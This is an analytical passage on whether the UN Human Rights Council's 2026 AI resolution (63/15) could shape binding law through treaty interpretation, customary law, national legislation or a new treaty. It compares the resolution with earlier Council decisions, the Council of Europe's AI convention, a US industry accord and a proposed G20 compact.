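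Existing human rights law is broadly worded, but Shany finds no general right to transparency in it. A defendant can demand a reasoned judgment from a court, but a job applicant whom a program ranked low may have no treaty right to an explanation from a private employer. Shany also finds only partial protection against manipulation, and almost no protection for a person who wants to deal with a human being rather than a machine.

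Resolution 63/15 may help to show what the human rights treaties mean. Courts interpreting a treaty take account of later agreements between its parties about its meaning. But the Council has only 47 members, while the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has more than 170 parties. In 2014, in Australia's case against Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as agreements on the meaning of the whaling convention, because some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them. The Court accepted that recommendations adopted by consensus may still be relevant to interpretation. A lawyer could therefore cite Resolution 63/15 to support a reading of the Covenant, but not as an agreement between its parties.

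A lawyer could use OHCHR's June 2026 study in the same way. It is more detailed than a resolution, though governments did not negotiate it.

Finally, somebody must have the authority to apply the wording of existing rights to the new technology. Shany is uneasy about leaving this to judges and expert committees. If they stretch existing rights too far, he argues, they can provoke a political backlash and turn privacy into a "mega-right" that is hard to define. He would prefer representative bodies to write the new rules. His concern is fair for rights that nobody has yet agreed on, such as a right to human contact, but it carries less weight for discrimination, where a judge only has to decide that a rejected applicant has the same protection from a biased program as from a biased recruiter.

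### Customary law

Customary international law can bind a state that has signed no treaty on the subject, unless the state objected persistently while the rule was forming. A customary rule forms when states generally and consistently follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*.

Some customary rules already apply to AI. A government that tortures a prisoner because a program identified him as a terrorist violates the customary ban on torture, and nobody needs to prove a separate custom about software. It is harder to tell whether rules specific to AI, such as a duty to explain an automated decision, are becoming custom.

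Supporters can first point out that every year from 2023 to 2026, UN bodies called on states to "refrain from or cease" using certain AI applications, usually without a vote. Campaigners already rely on this record. ICNL, an organisation that works on the law affecting civil society, calls for governments to prohibit or suspend uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. It says this is "not a radical proposition", because the principle is reflected in the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 and in UNESCO's Recommendation.

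States can, however, disagree with a text that the Council adopts by consensus. China and India dissociated themselves from its text on new technologies in 2023, and the United States has since stopped taking part in the Council's work. The International Court of Justice has said that a court should pay particular attention to the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects. China, India and the United States would have a strong claim to be among those states for rules on AI.

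Supporters then have to show that the repetition reflects what states believe the law to be. They have some support from the International Court of Justice. In 1986 it relied partly on states' attitudes to General Assembly resolutions when it found a customary ban on the use of force, and in 1996 it said that a series of resolutions may show such a belief gradually forming. But a government may join a consensus because the text doesn't bind it. When states agree that human dignity "should remain central" to AI, they may mean only that this would be desirable.

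The argument is weakest on practice. Every UN member could support ten resolutions saying that authorities must explain refusals based on AI. But if 40 countries required such explanations by law and the rest gave claimants no reasons, there would be plenty of evidence of belief and too little of practice. To show practice, a lawyer would look for statutes, court judgments, instructions to officials and refusals to buy systems that nobody can explain, from countries in every region.

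The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a resolution cannot by itself create a rule of customary law, although it may provide evidence of one or help one develop. The Commission accepts that states' conduct in connection with resolutions can count as practice, so a diplomat's explanation of her government's position has some value as evidence. But it calls for separate evidence of what states do and of what they believe the law to be. Otherwise governments could create binding rules by agreeing with each other often enough, whatever they did at home.

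Two earlier cases show how states' votes and conduct affect whether UN resolutions lead to binding law. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination, by 89 votes to 0 with 9 abstentions. Eighteen countries became independent that year, and many more followed. In 2019 the International Court of Justice concluded that self-determination had become a customary right by the mid-1960s. The Assembly had condemned the use of nuclear weapons many times, but in 1996 the Court found no customary rule specifically prohibiting their use. Many states had opposed those resolutions, and several still based their security on nuclear deterrence.

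AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, since governments endorse restraint at the UN while their police buy face recognition. But violations do not necessarily prevent a customary rule from forming. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state which defends its conduct by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. A government that calls its surveillance of protesters a rare emergency measure therefore weakens an emerging rule less than one that claims a general right to identify anyone in a crowd.

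### National laws

A parliament can make the Human Rights Council's standards binding at home without waiting for other countries. Non-binding standards have influenced AI law before. In November 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised the definition of an AI system in its non-binding principles. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both adopted in 2024, use very similar definitions.

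Legislators could copy the OECD's definition because it was precise. The Council's phrase "meaningful human oversight" is less precise, so they would have to decide for themselves who oversees what, how often, and with what power to change the result. The Council's text may therefore work better as an argument for passing a law than as a draft of one. It could also help campaigners. Shany argues that new human rights standards would give people affected by AI "a powerful vocabulary" for making demands, and that clearer standards might help companies apply human rights to their own products.

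A government that borrows the resolution's language may also fail to create the duty. It could pass a law that mentions accountability but gives the regulator no staff, and cite the Council's allowance for national capacities. A later parliament could repeal even a good law, or postpone it, as EU legislators did with their rules on high-risk systems. A law in Brazil would help people in Bangladesh only if the company found it easier to change its product everywhere.

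The influence of Resolution 63/15 will be difficult to measure. A country that passes an AI law in 2028 might have taken its human oversight clause from the AI Act, from the OECD or from a neighbour. The best evidence would be explicit references to the resolution in bills, court judgments or purchasing rules. If many countries passed similar laws because they believed that human rights required them, those laws would also supply the state practice that the case for a rule of customary international law now lacks.

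### A new treaty

Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, argue for a treaty and want the Human Rights Council to start the discussion. They present a draft, the Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights, which grew out of a July 2024 meeting in Munich and had contributions from more than 50 experts. The draft would prohibit harmful uses of AI and set up enforcement mechanisms. They also want international law to include rights to opt out, be forgotten, seek explanations and obtain remedies.

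They argue that the present rules have gaps and are fragmented, inconsistently enforced and led by Western countries. A treaty could cover the whole AI supply chain, from data collection onwards, and protect both individuals and groups such as indigenous peoples. One objection is that a single weak standard might be worse than several different ones if governments used it as an excuse to lower stronger national protections. A treaty can avoid this by stating that it sets only a minimum.

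Kriebitz and Corrigan also expect binding rules to change what states do, though they acknowledge that international law has no universally accepted authority to enforce it. The United States and China could stay out of a treaty, but a treaty can still have some effect without the major powers. Neither country joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, yet legal trade in these weapons almost disappeared. However, five European states announced in 2025 that they were leaving that convention because they feared Russia, and governments may feel a similar pressure to keep up with rivals in AI.

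The last step in the argument is that the Council could bring states together. Kriebitz and Corrigan point out that it endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and recognised the right to a healthy environment. But in November 2026, 57 governments voted against a non-binding General Assembly draft on AI, which is a bad sign for treaty talks. Shany notes that some human rights lawyers also fear that creating many new rights would devalue all of them, and that admitting a gap in existing rights would make it harder to rely on those rights during negotiations.

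On 28 August 2026, four days after Bangladesh announced its draft, the Oxford institute and the Geneva Academy brought together a small group of experts. According to the Geneva Academy's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Standard Setting*, the experts looked for gaps in protection in the light of earlier standard-setting and discussed what role the UN human rights system could play. The meeting was informal and could not commit any government.

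### What followed earlier Council resolutions

A UN human rights treaty normally begins with an explicit mandate for a group of states to draft it. In 2014 the Council set up an intergovernmental working group to "elaborate" a binding instrument on business and human rights. It used much the same wording in 2025 for one on the rights of older persons.

Resolution 63/15 very probably contains no mandate to start drafting a treaty. The Keystone-ATS report published by La Télé mentions a debate and an OHCHR report as follow-up, but no working group. A short news report could leave one out, and only the official text can settle the matter. But Bangladesh had promised not to create parallel mechanisms, and a decision to draft a treaty would have been the most important thing in the resolution, so the news report would probably have mentioned it.

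| Council decision | Result in the Council | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the Guiding Principles, 2011 | Adopted without a vote | Due diligence laws in several countries and the EU |
| Drafting a treaty on business and human rights, 2014 | 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions | Yearly talks, but no treaty by late 2025 |
| Recognising the right to a healthy environment, 2021 | 43 to 0, with 4 abstentions | Assembly resolution in 2022, International Court of Justice opinion in 2025 |
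| Drafting a convention on older persons, 2025 | Adopted without a vote | A working group with a mandate to draft |

The Guiding Principles are the best precedent for how a resolution without a treaty mandate can lead to binding law. The Council endorsed them in 2011, France passed a due diligence law in 2017, and Germany and Norway passed theirs in 2021. But the principles were far more detailed than Resolution 63/15 appears to be. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners, and produced 31 principles with a commentary on each.

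The principles also needed outside events to become law. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. French campaigners and legislators repeatedly cited the disaster when they argued for their law, and the Guiding Principles already described what companies should do. An AI disaster might also prompt legislation, but legislators would have to look beyond Resolution 63/15 for details of what to require.

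The right to a healthy environment is a less useful comparison than it seems. The Council recognised it in October 2021, and the General Assembly quickly followed in July 2022, by 161 votes to 0 with 8 abstentions. Shany cites the right as an example of human rights law adapting to a new problem. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the right is essential for the enjoyment of other human rights. The Court did not expressly say that the right is customary law, and lawyers disagree about whether the opinion implies it.

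The Council had wide national practice to build on when it recognised the right to a healthy environment in 2021. Its resolution noted that more than 155 states had already recognised some form of the right, for instance in constitutions, legislation or international agreements, and then stated the right in one clear sentence. Far fewer states have legislated for explainable AI or a right to a human decision, and nothing in the accounts of Resolution 63/15 suggests that the Council recognised a new right.

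The talks on business and human rights show that a mandate does not guarantee a treaty. Ecuador and South Africa led the 2014 resolution that mandated the talks, but the United States and the Council's EU members voted against it. The home countries of many large companies therefore had little commitment to the talks from the start. In November 2025, after 11 yearly sessions, Shany called the efforts "so far, futile".

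The decision on older persons had 81 sponsors, compared with the 13 that Shany counted for the AI resolution. It also came after a General Assembly working group had spent 14 years discussing whether existing law left gaps. An AI treaty would need some of this preparation too, though perhaps less. The Council can move faster when a treaty is narrow. It set up a working group in 2009 on a procedure for children to bring complaints to the UN, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting protocol in December 2011.

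### The follow-up in 2027

The first opportunity to discuss these questions is a meeting that the Council requested in its 2025 resolution on new technologies. According to UN Geneva, OHCHR is due to hold it before the Council's 64th session in early 2027 and submit a summary to that session. In June 2027 the Council will hold the discussion on AI that it promised in Resolution 63/15. OHCHR's report under that resolution is due about a year after its adoption, so probably at the autumn 2027 session.

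Unfortunately, states will hold their debate before they have the report, though they could still use the debate to tell OHCHR which gaps to examine. The next test will be a second resolution, if Bangladesh and its partners present one. A request for detailed guidelines, or for a group to study the case for a treaty, would be a step towards law, while another general debate and report would add little.

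A funding shortage has already kept OHCHR from some of its mandated tasks and could delay this work too. Velez notes that the UN faces major restructuring while it chooses a new Secretary-General, so its priorities may change. But OHCHR published its study on new technologies in June 2026, in time for the session at which it was due. A written report by officials is also easier to protect from cuts than a meeting that needs rooms, travel and interpreters.

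The world AI summit will also be in Geneva in June 2027. Switzerland wants it to focus on the risks of AI, according to a headline on La Télé's site. Governments usually end these summits with a political declaration, and even that can be difficult to agree on. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Human rights specialists will at least find it easier to attend both the summit and the Council's debate, since they are in the same city and month.

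### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already written one binding treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its framework convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first ten to sign. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It is uncertain whether that had happened by December 2026.

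Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights throughout their life cycle, assess risks and provide remedies. They must also consider whether certain uses require a moratorium or a ban. The UN's resolutions ask for similar measures but do not make them a legal duty.

The convention has wide exceptions. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party can choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* quotes the civil society group ECNL, which said that negotiators had "blatantly ignored" calls to avoid blanket exemptions and double standards for the private sector. Shany also cites the convention as an example of highly diluted content.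 Still, even a weak treaty creates legal duties, which a resolution cannot do however strong its wording, and the parties can add protocols later.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is unlikely to become global soon. The only states outside the Council that could sign it were the 11 that helped negotiate the text, and none of them is in Africa or South Asia. Other states, including Bangladesh, can join only once the convention is in force, and only if its parties unanimously agree to invite them. A government that objects to Western countries writing the rules for AI may not want to apply on those terms.

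### The US accord and the Manchester Compact

The United States signed the European convention under President Biden but has since turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, a week before the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

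The accord could change companies' behaviour sooner than the Council can, since the auditors should start work before the Council's debate. But it does little to develop human rights law. Companies' conduct does not count as state practice, and a government that asks for voluntary promises hardly shows that it believes the law already requires them. Auditors who test a model's safety may also overlook harm from how it is used, such as when an office refuses a woman benefits on the model's advice. The accord would matter more legally if Congress made its standards compulsory or courts began to treat them as the ordinary level of care in negligence cases.

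On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, so long negotiations could delay binding law in Britain.

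The Compact remains a proposal, and nothing published so far suggests that it would be a treaty. If the G20 agreed to it, the United States and China would both have accepted a principle of human oversight outside the Human Rights Council, which would be better evidence of a shared belief than the Council's consensus alone. None of the eight states in the core group is itself a G20 member, but the European Union represents Austria and Greece there, and the African Union represents Algeria and Egypt. Bangladesh would need an invitation from the British government to take part.
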